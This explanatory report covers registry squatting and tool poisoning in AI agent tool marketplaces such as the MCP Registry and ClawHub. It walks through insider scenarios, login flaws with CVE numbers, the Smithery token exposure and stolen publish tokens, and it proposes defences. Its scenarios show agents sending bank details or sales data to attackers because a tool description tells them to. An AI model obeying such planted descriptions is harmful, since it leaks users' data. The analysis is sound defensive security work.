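# Registry squatting in agent tool marketplaces: how fake tools get registered, why they last, and how registration can be controlled

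## What is a tool registry, and what does it mean to squat on one?

A tool registry is an online service that lists software tools for AI agents, with each tool's name, description, publisher and location. An agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as searching files, sending email or paying a bill. The model only produces text, so for each action it needs a tool, which is outside software that it can call by name. People usually call a registry a marketplace if it adds a public storefront with search, rankings or ratings. Registry squatting means publishing fake tools in a registry, either through insider access or by getting past a weak check on who may publish.

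Most of these services are very new. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), the open standard through which many agents connect to outside tools, dates from November 2024. The project behind it opened the official MCP Registry as a preview in September 2025, and the launch post described the registry as a "primary source of truth" on which other catalogues could build (Model Context Protocol, 2025). A year later, *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) used a census of 24,135 MCP servers, the programs that offer tools through the protocol. Afsar drew 400 at random from those that run from packages on npm, the main public store of JavaScript code, and tried to start each one. Only 48.8% completed the opening exchange of messages with a client, and 37.5% never started. A registry entry is therefore weak evidence that a working tool exists, let alone that the tool does what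 it claims.

### How an agent gets a tool

Suppose a software company called Norvale has a tool that reads a PDF invoice and returns the supplier, the amount and the due date. Norvale's developers write an MCP server around it and upload the code to npm. Then they log in to the MCP Registry and submit a short file with the server's name, a description, the location of its code and instructions for running it.

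The login method determines the reserved first part of a name, called the namespace. Under the Model Context Protocol authentication guide, a GitHub account called "norvale" yields names that begin with io.github.norvale, while proof of control over the domain norvale.com yields names that begin with com.norvale. The registry also checks that the npm package contains the same name, which developers must add before they upload the code, according to the Model Context Protocol tutorial for publishers.

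Once the entry is live, other catalogues copy it. Model Context Protocol calls these catalogues aggregators and expects them to fetch new data about once an hour and store it in their own databases. The copies matter more than the original for most users, because the maintainers do not want host applications (programs that run agents, such as the code editor VS Code) to read the official registry directly. The Model Context Protocol overview of the registry directs these applications to marketplaces and other downstream catalogues instead.

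Somebody then installs the server. Installing a local server means running a stranger's code on one's own machine. For example, *The State of MCP Registries*, by the security firm SafeDep, traces the entry for SafeDep's own tool to a single command that fetches a ready-made program image from GitHub's image store and runs it. Other MCP servers run remotely, so the client sends the user's data to a stranger's machine.

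When the agent starts work, its client (the component that implements the protocol) requests a list of tools from each connected server. The server returns each tool's name, description and input format. The model reads the list and picks a tool, and the client sends the call. The Model Context Protocol specification describes tools as "model-controlled" because the model chooses which ones to call. It recommends that a human be able to refuse any call, but lets application developers decide how that works.

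Someone who reads a registry entry may not see the tool descriptions that the model will read. Those come from the running server, which may change its list of tools over time. The registry holds a separate, much shorter description of the server as a whole, which Model Context Protocol limits to 100 characters.

### Catalogues of entries and stores of code

The working group that runs the Model Context Protocol (MCP) Registry defines it in its charter as "a metadata catalog, not a package registry". The code is stored in separate package registries. Model Context Protocol's *Package Types* lists those the MCP Registry accepts, including npm, PyPI for Python, NuGet for .NET, crates.io for Rust and Docker Hub for container images. The maintainers leave security scanning to these package registries and to downstream aggregators. In their moderation policy, they advise users to assume "minimal-to-no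 moderation" of the official MCP Registry.

Because of this division, an ordinary fake tool needs both an entry in the catalogue and a package in a store. The matching name inside the package shows that whoever published the entry had the cooperation of whoever published the package. An attacker who creates both from scratch passes this check as easily as Norvale does, so the match is not evidence of either party's intentions. A remote server has no package to check, so the registry confirms only that the publisher controls the name, and does not test whether the publisher controls the web address the entry points to.

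Skill marketplaces work differently. A skill is a package of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to do a particular kind of task. ClawHub, the marketplace for the OpenClaw agent, stores the skill files themselves. According to OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works*, each listing shows the skill's owner, published versions, download and star counts, and security scan result. OpenClaw lets anyone upload skills if their GitHub account is older than a set minimum. The marketplace grew quickly when the agent became popular in the first half of 2026. *After the Party*, a measurement study from that year, found that the number of visible skills nearly doubled in 91 days and that the most popular tenth of skills received 46.93% of all downloads.

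Companies also run private registries. The official registry does not accept servers that only a narrow group can reach, so a firm that wants to list internal tools has to host its own catalogue. Anthropic's documentation page *MCP Subregistry Server* adds that an organisation might run one to control which servers its AI tools can use. A private registry usually has few publishers, and its users place a lot of trust in what it lists.

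There are more registries on the public side. *Ads for Agents* (2026) found 155 candidate directories of MCP servers and kept 41 after dropping duplicates, small lists, private catalogues and unreadable sites. Of the 41, eight were official registries or the catalogues of particular clients, fifteen were commercial and eighteen were curated lists. Their standards vary widely. UpGuard (2026), which sells monitoring of these marketplaces, put GitHub's catalogue at about 57 servers, all of them official, and the marketplace MCP.so at more than 16,500 with no moderation.

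### Three forms of tool squatting

The term "tool squatting" is modeled on domain squatting, which means registering web addresses that take advantage of someone else's name. Narajala, Huang and Habler (2025), in *Securing GenAI Multi-Agent Systems Against Tool Squatting*, define tool squatting as the "deceptive registration or representation" of a tool, capability or other resource that agents rely on. The attacker aims to mislead other agents or exploit the way they discover tools. The paper divides tool squatting into three types.

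| Type | Actor | What the actor does | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration squatting | Insider with administrator rights | Registers fake tools or MCP servers | The tool registry |
| Description poisoning | Internal agent | Alters a tool's description or other metadata on an MCP server | The discovery process |
| MCP server spoofing | Insider or outsider | Hosts a deceptive server that impersonates a tool | The agents that connect to it |

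Norvale's invoice reader can illustrate all three. Suppose a customer's finance agents find their tools in a private company registry. In registration squatting, a registry administrator adds an entry for an "Invoice Auditor" that supposedly checks invoices for fraud but has no honest developer. Norvale's own entry is unchanged, and the fake doesn't use Norvale's name. The finance agents find the new tool because the company's registry lists it, and they have no reason to doubt the listing.

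In description poisoning, the agents still call Norvale's genuine tool, at its usual address and with its original code. But someone with access to the server has edited the tool's description to list the company's bank details as a required part of every request, so the agents supply them. In server spoofing, the attacker leaves the genuine tool and its description unchanged and sets up a separate server that poses as Norvale's invoice reader. Any agent that connects to that server hands over its invoices.

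These types overlap. A fake registry entry has to lead somewhere, often to a spoofed server. In Narajala and colleagues' example of registration squatting, a rogue administrator registers a fake code-analysis tool, and the attack involves a server disguised as an official one. The table is most useful for showing where the deception enters the system, because that determines who can stop it.

Registry squatting corresponds to the first row, but with a wider set of actors. Narajala and colleagues had company registries in mind and named an internal administrator as the attacker. In a public registry, an outsider can achieve the same result by defeating the login or by using a stolen publish token, the credential that the registry accepts as proof of permission to publish. If a marketplace lets any GitHub account of sufficient age publish, a person can list a fake tool without defeating any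 check. The check works as intended, but it only establishes that the person controls an account. Whether that counts as weak authentication depends on what users take a listing to mean.

The founding paper analyzes threats and proposes a design for a safer registry, but it contains no experiment. It leaves the simulation of squatting attacks, by insiders and by outsiders, to future work and reports no detection rates for its design. The three types come from reasoning about how the protocols work, so the table doesn't show how common each type is or how often it deceives agents.

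### How squatting differs from a look-alike name

An older trick is to choose a name that people will confuse with a trusted one. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a taxonomy of attacks on the protocol, distinguishes two versions. In the first, an attacker publishes a server whose identifier closely resembles a genuine one, so that users or configuration files connect to it by accident. A server called "norvalle-invoices" would be an example. In the second, the attacker's server offers a tool with the same or nearly the same name as a trusted tool.

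A look-alike imitates a genuine tool with a good reputation and relies on someone making a mistake. An ordinary account is enough to register a misspelled name. The fake Invoice Auditor works without a famous original or a typing error, because its credibility comes from the registry that lists it. An agent that looks for an invoice tool and picks the Auditor has read the entry correctly, but the entry is false. An attacker can also combine the two methods by using stolen access to publish under a genuine tool's name. This is worse than either method alone, because even a careful reader would see nothing wrong.

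Namespaces help with only part of the look-alike problem. Only someone who controls norvale.com can publish under com.norvale, but anyone can open a GitHub account with a similar name, and SafeDep points out that the registry's login checks don't stop typosquatting (registering likely misspellings). The protocol itself offers even less protection. Its specification calls for tool names to be unique only within a single server, and it advises against relying on a server's own name to tell servers apart.

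Two studies of how common imitation is reached different results, probably because they sampled differently. UpGuard examined 18,000 configuration files for the coding agent Claude Code and found developers already installing servers under mistyped and near-identical names. It also counted between three and fifteen look-alikes per brand on MCP.so. Afsar found that 2.8% of real MCP tools nearly duplicated another tool, but both tools in each pair came from the same server, so no author's tools closely resembled another author's. UpGuard searched for names close to well-known brands, where imitators have something to gain, though an unofficial server with a brand in its name may be honest. Afsar compared tools from a few hundred servers drawn at random, a sample that would mostly miss imitators clustered around a few famous targets.

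### Who can write to a registry

What a squatter can do depends on their level of write access. The lowest level belongs to publishers, who can add or change entries under one namespace. On the MCP Registry, anyone with a GitHub account can be a publisher. Each user is limited by default to ten publications a day, according to Model Context Protocol's *Admin Operations*, a guide for the registry's staff. An automated build process that holds a token can also be a publisher, so whoever controls the process can publish.

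A namespace owner controls the account or domain from which the namespace derives, and so decides who else may publish under it. The registry gives control of a GitHub organisation's namespace only to members with the Owner role, because anyone with control can overwrite existing entries as well as add new ones. A domain's namespace is controlled by whoever can edit the domain's DNS records or place a file at a fixed location on its website. In many companies that person is a web administrator who may not know of the MCP Registry.

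Registry administrators have authority over every namespace. On the MCP Registry, they can edit everything in any entry except the server's name, take entries down, and publish without the daily limit. An administrator could leave the name com.norvale/invoices in place and change the code it points to. OpenClaw lets ClawHub's moderators delete skills, ban users, and restore skills that user reports have hidden. In the private registry that Narajala and colleagues propose, only administrators can register tools, so the publisher and the administrator are the same person.

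The people who run the registry's servers and database hold the strongest position. Logins, namespace checks and daily limits apply only to requests that arrive through the registry's public interface, so someone who can write directly to the database bypasses them all. That person may also be able to alter the audit log, which records who changed what and when, if the registry keeps it on the same machines.

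Another group can change what a listed tool does without write access to the registry. The MCP Registry stores only a pointer, so whoever controls the remote server it points to can change the tool's behaviour without changing the entry. Control of that location can also pass to someone else. *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) identifies a risk of this kind in registries that point to code on GitHub, where the owner of the hosting account may delete or rename the account after the registry has listed the server.

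## How can an insider put a fake tool into a registry?

An insider puts a fake tool into a registry by logging in and publishing it. The insider already has the right to add entries, so they don't have to bypass any check, and the fake looks like any other listing. The harm depends on what else the insider controls. An insider who can only add entries has to wait for agents to find and choose the fake, but one who also sets the rules on which agents may use which tools can get agents to use it much sooner.

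### A rogue administrator registers a code scanner

Narajala and colleagues work through such an attack inside a company. They describe the company's system as four components: the agents, the tools, the access policy (what each agent may do with each tool) and the discovery mechanism agents use to find tools. At the start, every agent and tool is benign. Administrators may register new tools and change certain policies.

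The rogue administrator first registers an MCP server called SecureCodeAnalyzerV2, advertising "Advanced Vulnerability Scanning and Automated Fixes" and requesting full access to all the company's code repositories. The discovery mechanism then presents this false entry to agents as a legitimate code-analysis tool, while the access policy remains unchanged.

The administrator then adds a rule that permits all code-scanning agents to use the new server on all repositories. Narajala and colleagues call this step optional but likely. They write that the new policy "mandates or highly recommends" the tool, though the rule they print only permits it. Unlike a mandated tool, a permitted one still has to compete with whatever scanner the company already uses. Narajala and colleagues think broad permission is often enough.

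Finally, the agents start scanning code with the server, and it silently inserts backdoors (hidden ways into a program). These are easier to miss because the server is advertised as fixing problems as well as finding them, so users expect it to change code. Deleting the registry entry afterwards would not undo the harm. Somebody would have to check every change the tool had made, including those in software the company had already shipped. The server could also have recorded the prompts and credentials that agents sent to it.

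| Step | What changes | Check that would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Registering the server | Tool list and discovery | Review of the server by someone else before it goes live |
| Widening the policy | Access policy | A policy owner who is not the person registering tools |
| Planting the backdoors | Code repositories | Read-only access for scanners, or human review of each code change |

Narajala and colleagues' design includes the review before listing, and the other two checks follow from the steps of the scenario. Unlike the rest, the checks on the repositories operate outside the registry, so a registry administrator cannot switch them off unless the same person also runs the repositories.

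### The design assumes an honest administrator

The safer registry that Narajala and colleagues propose would, in its basic form, do little against a rogue administrator. Only administrators could register tools, register agents and write policies, and the main form of verification would be the administrator's decision to register something. Narajala and colleagues write that under this design "malicious entities cannot register deceptive representations", but they list as a limitation their assumption that "we always have a trusted administrator", which fails when the administrator is the attacker.

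The design allows approval by a security team or by two people, and this is the option that addresses an insider attack, because someone other than the attacker has to agree.

Two other parts of the design would probably fail here. The first is a trust score for each tool, which agents could use to avoid risky ones. The registry would calculate it from how current the tool's version is, known vulnerabilities in the software it depends on, the vendor's record of fixing flaws and signs of active exploitation. A backdoor written for one company would not appear in any public list of vulnerabilities, so a new malicious server built from up-to-date components could score well. The administrator also supplies the list of components. The second is temporary credentials, each limited to a particular tool and operation. These would prevent the backdoors if the policy allowed scanners only to read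 code, but in the scenario the attacker writes the policy.

### An insider edits the description of a real tool

In Narajala and colleagues' other scenario, the insider needs less power. A company's agents already have permission to use Data Aggregator, a tool that collects sales data and runs on a legitimate internal MCP server. An insider gains the ability to edit the tool's description, perhaps through direct access to the server or a weak update process, and adds a claim that the tool also sends a copy of the data to an outside backup service. The insider controls that service. An agent reads the description, takes the backup for a normal feature and may itself send the sales data to the service.

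The attack adds no entry to the registry and doesn't change the access policy, so a company that carefully reviewed every new registration would miss it.

This scenario has a gap, however, because editing a description does not make a tool send data anywhere. Narajala and colleagues suggest that the agent could make a separate call to the outside service, or that the insider could also alter the tool's code. The separate call works only if the agent can reach arbitrary outside addresses, so a company could block it by restricting its agents' outgoing connections. The company could detect altered code by comparing the running program with an approved version. Experiments are needed to measure how often a real agent would follow such a description.

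The proposed remedy for the Data Aggregator attack is a central registry that stores a verified description of each tool, so that a client can check what the server provides against it. The official MCP Registry cannot currently do this because it does not hold descriptions of individual tools. In a private registry that did hold them, the registry administrator would control the approved wording, so the remedy would give more power to the person who carries out the SecureCodeAnalyzerV2 attack.

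### How much power real administrators have

Narajala and colleagues cite no real incident behind either scenario, but the rogue administrator's powers exist in current products. Stacklok's registry software has a "super-admin" role that bypasses the checks on who may see or change each entry. A person with this role can publish and delete entries in any registry on the server. Stacklok advises customers to grant the role sparingly and only to platform operators who need unrestricted access.

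The change of policy also has a counterpart in GitHub's Copilot coding assistant. GitHub's *Restrict MCP server access to a custom registry* explains how companies that pay for Copilot can choose the registry that their developers' software reads and set a policy on which MCP servers it may use. Owners of the company's GitHub enterprise or organisation control both settings, so an owner who also ran the registry would have all the powers in the scenario. GitHub describes the feature as a preview and recommends a centrally managed settings file as a more secure method.

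Model Context Protocol's undated guide for administrators of the official MCP Registry describes one person editing an entry by downloading it, changing it and uploading the new version, with no second approval. Maintainers who want an administrator account ask for one on the project's chat server. The Model Context Protocol charter for the registry's working group, dated April 2026, names four active members, three of them maintainers. The charter sets out who decides on technical designs and changes to the specification, but its table of decisions doesn't list edits to individual entries.

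An administrator of the official registry could carry out only part of the SecureCodeAnalyzerV2 attack. A false entry would spread to the aggregators that copy the registry, so it would reach far more people than an entry in a company's private catalogue. But the administrator could not require or permit anyone's agents to use the tool, because the official registry does not set any company's access policy.

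### Dishonest staff, stolen accounts and people who have left

An insider attack can come from a dishonest employee or from an outsider using an employee's stolen account. Narajala and colleagues describe the attacker in the code-scanner scenario both as a rogue administrator and as a compromised one. Stronger login protection doesn't stop a dishonest employee, who logs in with their own account. It does help against account theft, as do alerts to the account's real holder, who may not know about the theft. Requiring a second person's approval helps in both cases, unless the attacker has an accomplice or has stolen two accounts. The audit log would show the same account name either way, so investigators would need other evidence to determine whether the employee was responsible.

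Former staff are a third group, and they keep their access only because nobody has withdrawn it. Withdrawing it can take time and several steps, as it did in the official registry's own team. The April charter listed two people as emeritus members but still marked them as maintainers. At the end of May, one of the group's leads proposed removing both from the GitHub team for registry maintainers (Antanavicius, 2026, *chore: align registry roster with WG charter*). The project accepted the change on 3 June, eight weeks after the charter's date.

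The change did not affect their accounts at the project's own email domain, which a separate system manages. The administrator guide requires such an account, but having one does not show that a person has administrator rights. One of the two still maintained another part of the project, and nothing in the change suggests that either misused anything. Antanavicius also created a lower tier of collaborators, who can contribute to the registry's code without becoming administrators of its repository or receiving a project email account.

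Publishers face the same problem with former employees, and those who use a web domain can easily overlook it. To publish under com.norvale, someone at Norvale, the invoice-software company from the earlier example, creates a pair of cryptographic keys. The public key goes into the domain's DNS records, and the private key serves as the login. According to the Model Context Protocol authentication guide, the registry tries every valid key in those records. If the web administrator who created the keys leaves the company and keeps a copy of the private key, that person can go on publishing as Norvale until somebody deletes the old record, even if Norvale has added a new key. Model Context Protocol tells publishers to remove records they no longer need.

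The GitHub login is safer in this respect. The registry looks up a person's role in the organisation when they log in, so an owner whom Norvale has removed from its GitHub organisation cannot log in again as Norvale.

### Members with more rights than they need

The largest group of potential insiders is ordinary members of an organisation who can publish in its name but have no need to. The official MCP Registry used to let any member of a GitHub organisation publish under that organisation's namespace.

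Suppose Norvale's GitHub organisation has sixty members, including interns, contractors and designers. Under the old rule, any of them could have added a server under io.github.norvale. They could also have overwritten the invoice reader's entry to point to a new package of their own, which would have passed the registry's check because it contained the matching name. Customers would have seen a new version of a familiar tool from its usual publisher.

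The current rule closes this gap by reserving the namespace for members with the Owner role. Model Context Protocol describes the rule as preventive and mentions no case of a member abusing the old rule.

It also gives no date for the change, but the rule probably dates from the second half of 2026. Model Context Protocol's *How to Authenticate When Publishing to the Official MCP Registry*, in a copy from April 2026, offers organisation namespaces without mentioning the Owner role, and a July 2026 copy of its *How to Automate Publishing with GitHub Actions* doesn't mention the role either. However, copies can be out of date, and documentation sometimes lags behind software.

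As a side effect, the stricter rule stops even genuine owners from getting their organisation's namespace through the registry's ordinary interactive login. That login uses a type of GitHub credential that cannot read a person's organisation memberships, so GitHub returns an empty list and the registry grants only the personal namespace. The check fails safely, but it leaves organisations that publish through GitHub with two other routes, and each can give publishing rights back to people who are not owners.

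One way is to use a personal access token, a long-lived password for software, which an owner of the organisation creates. The token needs permission to read the owner's role in the organisation, but no access to any code. Although it can do very little on GitHub, it lets its holder publish or overwrite any server under the organisation's name on the registry. A security team that ranked its tokens by their powers on GitHub would therefore rank this one near the bottom.

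Companies often store such a token in a code repository's settings so that an automated job can publish each new release. By default, anyone who can write to the repository can run a job that has access to the token. Model Context Protocol warns that this "quietly widens publish access to everyone with write access". It recommends storing the token in a protected environment, a GitHub feature that can limit which jobs read it. The environment protects the token only once it has rules. Norvale could restrict it to code that a colleague has reviewed and, for the strongest protection, also require a named person to approve each publication.

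The other route needs no stored token. The release job runs on GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, and GitHub gives the job a signed statement of which repository it belongs to. According to an advisory in OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, the registry's code used these statements to grant publishing permission based on who owned the repository, regardless of the role of the person who started the job. If the code still works this way, anyone who can run a suitable job in any of Norvale's repositories can publish as Norvale, even if they are not an owner. To reduce that group, Norvale would have to use its own GitHub settings to limit who can change or start a release job.

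## How does weak registry authentication let outsiders publish?

An outsider can publish a fake tool by passing a login check with few requirements, exploiting a flaw in the check, or obtaining someone else's credential. Passing the check is easiest, since the official MCP Registry accepts anyone with a GitHub account. A flaw or a stolen credential is more useful to an attacker because it may let them publish the fake under a name that users already trust.

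### How the official registry ties a publisher to a name

All four of the registry's login methods end with the publisher's command-line program sending the registry a proof of identity. The registry checks the proof and returns a publish token that specifies which names the holder may use. *auth* (2025), pkg.go.dev's reference documentation for the registry's login code, lists a separate exchange for each kind of proof.

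The simplest method is to log in with GitHub by hand. A developer at Norvale, the invoice-software company, runs the login command, opens a GitHub page and types the short code that the command displayed. GitHub then issues a credential, which the program sends to the registry. The registry uses GitHub to identify the account behind the credential and grants access to the names that belong to it.

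An automated release job on GitHub Actions logs in with an identity token, a statement signed by GitHub that names the repository's owner. The registry verifies the signature and lets the job publish under that owner's names.

The other two methods require the publisher to prove control of a web domain. In the DNS method, the publishing program signs the current time with Norvale's private key, and the registry checks the signature against the public key in the DNS records of norvale.com. Because the signature covers the time, the registry can reject an old signature that someone has copied.

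Alternatively, Norvale can put the public key in a file at a fixed address on its website. The registry's servers fetch the file and, according to Model Context Protocol, do not follow redirects, so a company that forwards an old domain to someone else's site doesn't hand over the old domain's names. The registry also refuses to contact addresses inside private networks, since an outsider chooses the domain it contacts. releasealert.dev's *modelcontextprotocol/registry* records that this filter missed some less common forms of internet address until version 1.7.7. That flaw endangered the registry's own network, but not anyone's namespace.

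Glama's *MCP Registry*, a copy of the project's introductory notes, describes the DNS record as proof for a domain and its subdomains, and the file as proof for the domain alone. This difference makes sense because anyone who can edit a domain's DNS records can already create subdomains, while someone who can upload a file to the main website may not control them.

| Login method | What it proves | Who else could pass it |
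|---|---|---|
| GitHub login | Control of a GitHub account | Anyone who takes over the account |
| GitHub Actions | The job runs in a repository that belongs to the named owner | Anyone who can start or alter a suitable job there |
| DNS record | Possession of a private key that matches the domain's records | Anyone who can edit the records or copy the key |
| Website file | Possession of a private key that matches the file on the site | Anyone who can replace the file or copy the key |

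These checks let the registry test whether someone controls an account or domain at login, but not how they got it, so a thief or the buyer of a lapsed domain also passes. Model Context Protocol slightly overstates what the checks can do when it says they are meant to ensure that "only the legitimate owner" can publish under that name.

Because the check verifies control of a name and not the tool itself, it mostly helps users who already trust that name. If they trust com.norvale, they have some reason to think that its next version comes from the same people. The check gives them almost no basis for judging a tool published under a name they have never seen before.

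### A token that worked at the wrong registry

Two flaws that weakened even this limited guarantee became public in May 2026. Each has a CVE number, the standard public identifier for a software vulnerability.

CVE-2026-44428 affected the GitHub Actions login. An identity token has an "audience" field that names the service it is for, and a service is supposed to reject tokens meant for any other service. But the publishing program always requested the audience "mcp-registry" from GitHub, regardless of which registry it was about to contact, and every registry that ran the project's code accepted that value. According to OSV, a token sent to one registry would therefore also work at another.

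Suppose Norvale tests its release job against a registry run by a business partner. The job sends the partner's registry a token that identifies Norvale. A dishonest partner, or someone who has broken into its registry, could use that token to log in to the official registry as Norvale, then add servers under io.github.norvale or update the ones already there. They wouldn't need to steal a password or break into Norvale's GitHub account.

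The attack worked only if the publisher used the GitHub Actions login and contacted a registry other than the one under attack. The operator of that other registry, or an intruder in it, then had to capture the token and use it before it expired. Publishers who had only ever used the official registry were not exposed to a hostile operator elsewhere. Those who tried out test or private registries were most at risk.

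The severity ratings reflect these conditions. In the public vulnerability catalogue GCVE (2026), the flaw has a score of 2.1 out of 10 (Low) from GitHub and 4.7 (Medium) from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Part of the gap may come from GitHub using version 4.0 of the scoring rules and the NVD using version 3.1. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had recorded no exploitation as of 15 May 2026. On 1 October, EPSS, a widely used forecasting model, estimated the chance of exploitation in the following month at about 0.3%.

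Both scores assume no loss of confidentiality. That is reasonable for the registry, whose entries are public, but it leaves out the people whose agents install the tools. An agent that installed a fake update to Norvale's invoice reader would send it real invoices, so a low score for a registry flaw can understate the harm a squatter could do with it.

OSV recommends giving every registry its own audience value, having the publishing program request the value for the registry it is contacting, and having the server accept only that value. The project fixed the flaw in version 1.7.6. A company that runs its own copy of the registry should upgrade both the publishing program and the server, since both contained the mistake.

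A registry that checks tokens could still accept ones issued for another registry if it is misconfigured. Stacklok's registry software checks each token's audience (the service it was issued for) against a value the operator chooses. The examples in Stacklok's *Authentication configuration* use "registry-api". Two registries that both kept this value and trusted the same login provider would accept each other's tokens.

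### A check that the registry skipped when another service was busy

The other flaw, CVE-2026-45781, affected how the registry checks that an entry matches its package. For a tool distributed as a container image (a program bundled with everything it needs to run), the registry downloads the image's details and looks for a label containing the server's name.

The registry fetched these details without an account, and image hosts such as Docker Hub limit how often anonymous users can fetch them. If the host refused a request because of this limit, the registry accepted the entry without reading the label. OSV's *CVE-2026-45781* (2026) notes that the registry treated such a failure as an error for every other package type, including npm and PyPI.

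The developers chose this behavior deliberately. GCVE's *GHSA-2V5F-5R6W-P67R* (2026), which reproduces the full report by Ryan Vonbrubeck, who discovered the flaw, quotes a comment in the code: "we prioritize UX over strict validation during high traffic". The developers didn't want honest publishers to fail because of somebody else's traffic limit. Security engineers call this failing open, and NVD's *CVE-2026-45781 Detail* (2026) classes it under "Not Failing Securely".

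An attacker needed only a free GitHub account and a time when the image host was refusing requests, because the registry then did not check any publisher's ownership of images from that host. The host refuses requests during normal busy periods, and Vonbrubeck found that an outsider could also cause it to do so.

This flaw gave the attacker less power than the audience flaw did. They could publish an entry under their own name that listed a well-known company's image as its package, but they could not change the company's own entries or image. A user who installed the tool would therefore receive the company's genuine software.

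Vonbrubeck proposed rating the severity of this as Medium, arguing that marketplaces and clients may display the image's name next to the entry and so suggest a connection that doesn't exist. On 13 May a maintainer settled on Low, with a score of 3.5, because the effect stayed within the attacker's own namespace and users still received the original image.

The maintainer's argument holds for the software in that first entry, but it is less convincing for squatting, where the attacker wants a false association with a respected company. The attacker could also publish a later version of the entry that points to their own image. That version would legitimately pass the label check and inherit any trust the first version had earned.

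Vonbrubeck demonstrated the flaw on a local copy of the registry with a stand-in for the image host, and sent nothing to the live service. Genevois Informatique's *CVE 2026 45781* (2026) reproduces CISA's assessment of "poc", meaning that a proof of concept existed but the agency knew of no attacks.

Vonbrubeck suggested that the registry reject the entry and ask the publisher to try again later, as it already did for other package types. The registry could also log in to the image host, which would give it a larger allowance that anonymous traffic couldn't use up. To keep accepting entries in busy periods, the maintainers could queue each one and check it once the host recovered. Version 1.7.9 fixed the flaw.

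However, a stricter check on new entries doesn't affect those the registry accepted earlier. It may have accepted some of them without the label check even though no attacker was involved. The old code recorded each skipped check in the server's log, so an operator who still has those logs can work out which entries to recheck.

### Registries with the login switched off

Some registry software can run without a login. The official registry's code includes an anonymous method that gives a publish token to anyone who asks. The method is meant for local testing, and pkg.go.dev carries a warning not to enable it in production because it "bypasses normal authentication". Someone who sets up a private registry from the same code could leave it on by mistake.

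Stacklok's software also has an anonymous mode, which an operator turns on by disabling the default login requirement. Stacklok warns that the mode provides no access control and should not run in production, but the same page lists "internal deployments behind corporate firewalls" as one of its uses. A firewall keeps out the public internet but not employees, contractors, a compromised laptop or the company's own AI agents, which often run inside the network and can send web requests. An agent that follows a malicious instruction in a document could write to such a registry as easily as an administrator could.

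Stacklok also mentions a safer arrangement, in which another component, such as a gateway, checks each user before the request reaches the registry. This works only if every request has to go through that component.

Open publishing also makes other flaws easier to exploit. Before version 1.7.7, the official registry's web page did not properly clean the website address that a publisher could add to an entry, so a malicious entry could run code in the browser of anyone who visited the home page. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-44429 Detail*, GitHub rated the flaw 5.1 (Medium), and anyone able to obtain a publish token could plant such an entry. Anyone with a GitHub account could get a token for the official registry, and a copy with anonymous login enabled gave one to anyone who could reach the server.

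Neither Stacklok nor the official project reports how many live registries run without a login, so it is hard to judge how common the problem is.

### Smithery and the platform underneath

A registry can check every publisher correctly and still lose control of its tools if an outsider takes over the machines that build or run them. This nearly happened in June 2025 at Smithery, one of the early MCP marketplaces. Unlike the official registry, Smithery also hosted many of the servers it listed, building container images from the authors' GitHub repositories and running them.

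The security firm GitGuardian found that Smithery let authors choose which folder to build from without restricting the choice to their own files. A hostile author could make the build read other files on Smithery's machine, including one that held a token for Fly.io, the cloud service where Smithery ran its customers' servers.

The build machine needed the token only to store finished images. But Fly.io used the same type of token to store images and to control running machines, and this token had permission for both. It gave access to an account with 3,243 applications, most of them hosted MCP servers and some of them parts of Smithery's own infrastructure. GitGuardian confirmed that the token could be used to run commands with full administrator rights on a hosted server. The firm also recorded traffic to one server, which contained a client's key for a search service.

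With this token, an attacker could have changed what a listed tool did without publishing anything. The tool's entry, publisher name and public source code would all have stayed the same. Every check on the publisher would still have passed because the publisher was genuine, and a user who inspected the source code would not have seen the code that was actually running. The attacker could also have collected the passwords and keys that users sent to thousands of servers. GitGuardian noted that many of these servers relied on long-lived keys.

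GitGuardian noticed the flaw on 10 June and reported it on 13 June, once it had a complete demonstration. Smithery replied the same day, replaced the exposed token on 14 June and completed the fix on 15 June. GitGuardian said it found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. *Smithery.ai fixes path traversal flaw that exposed 3,000 MCP servers* (French, 2025) reports the same, but the story relies on GitGuardian's findings, so it is not independent confirmation. Neither account describes a search of Smithery's records for earlier intruders, so the lack of reported abuse does not establish that none occurred.

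GitGuardian could reach the token because Smithery didn't confine each build to the author's own files. The token also allowed more than image storage, so it gave direct control over the running servers. The theft of a token limited to image storage would still have been serious, but it would not have given that control. A similar flaw in the official registry would do less damage because that registry doesn't host servers. Somebody who took over its machines could change where entries point, but could not read the tools' traffic.

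The login methods described earlier depend on accounts at outside platforms, which the registry doesn't control. A GitHub namespace is only as secure as the GitHub account behind it, and a domain namespace is only as secure as the company's account with its DNS provider.

### Long-lived publish tokens

Skill registries commonly rely on a weaker credential than any of the official registry's identity proofs. The typical publish token lasts until someone revokes it, covers every skill the account owns, and works without a second factor such as a code from the owner's phone. A thief can therefore wait months before using a stolen token, replace all of the owner's skills at once, and skip the login page where a second factor would apply.

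OpenClaw's *Auth* describes how publishers sign in to ClawHub, the skill marketplace for the OpenClaw agent. A publisher signs in through GitHub in a browser, ClawHub creates a token, and the command-line program saves it in a settings file on the publisher's computer. Two-factor authentication on GitHub protects the sign-in, but it does not protect the saved token from somebody who copies the file. Other programs running under the same user account can usually read such files, and these programs may include skills the publisher has installed. A malicious skill could therefore steal the token and use it to publish more malicious skills under a trusted name.

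Publishers also copy the token to other systems. OpenClaw has a command that prints the saved token so that they can paste it into the settings of an automated release system. Anyone who can read that system's secrets can then publish with the same permissions.

ClawHub requires a publisher's GitHub account to be at least 14 days old, a rule that OpenClaw lists among the marketplace's defences. The rule slows down someone who creates a batch of new accounts after a ban, but an attacker can avoid the delay by creating them two weeks ahead. It doesn't stop a thief with a stolen token, since the victim's account is probably years old.

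The official registry's own publish token is much harder to misuse because one obtained through GitHub lasts only five minutes, according to GCVE. That limit protects only against theft of the publish token itself. Someone who steals a GitHub access token or domain key can request a new publish token whenever the last one expires. The GitHub Actions login avoids most of this problem because GitHub creates a new identity token for each job.

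A publisher who learns that a token was stolen can quickly disable it on ClawHub. OpenClaw's *Using ClawHub* says publishers can revoke tokens on the website, and tokens also stop working if ClawHub bans or disables the account. Until the stolen token is disabled, ClawHub cannot tell from the token alone whether the owner or a thief is publishing.

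## Why publish fakes in many categories, and why do agents choose them?

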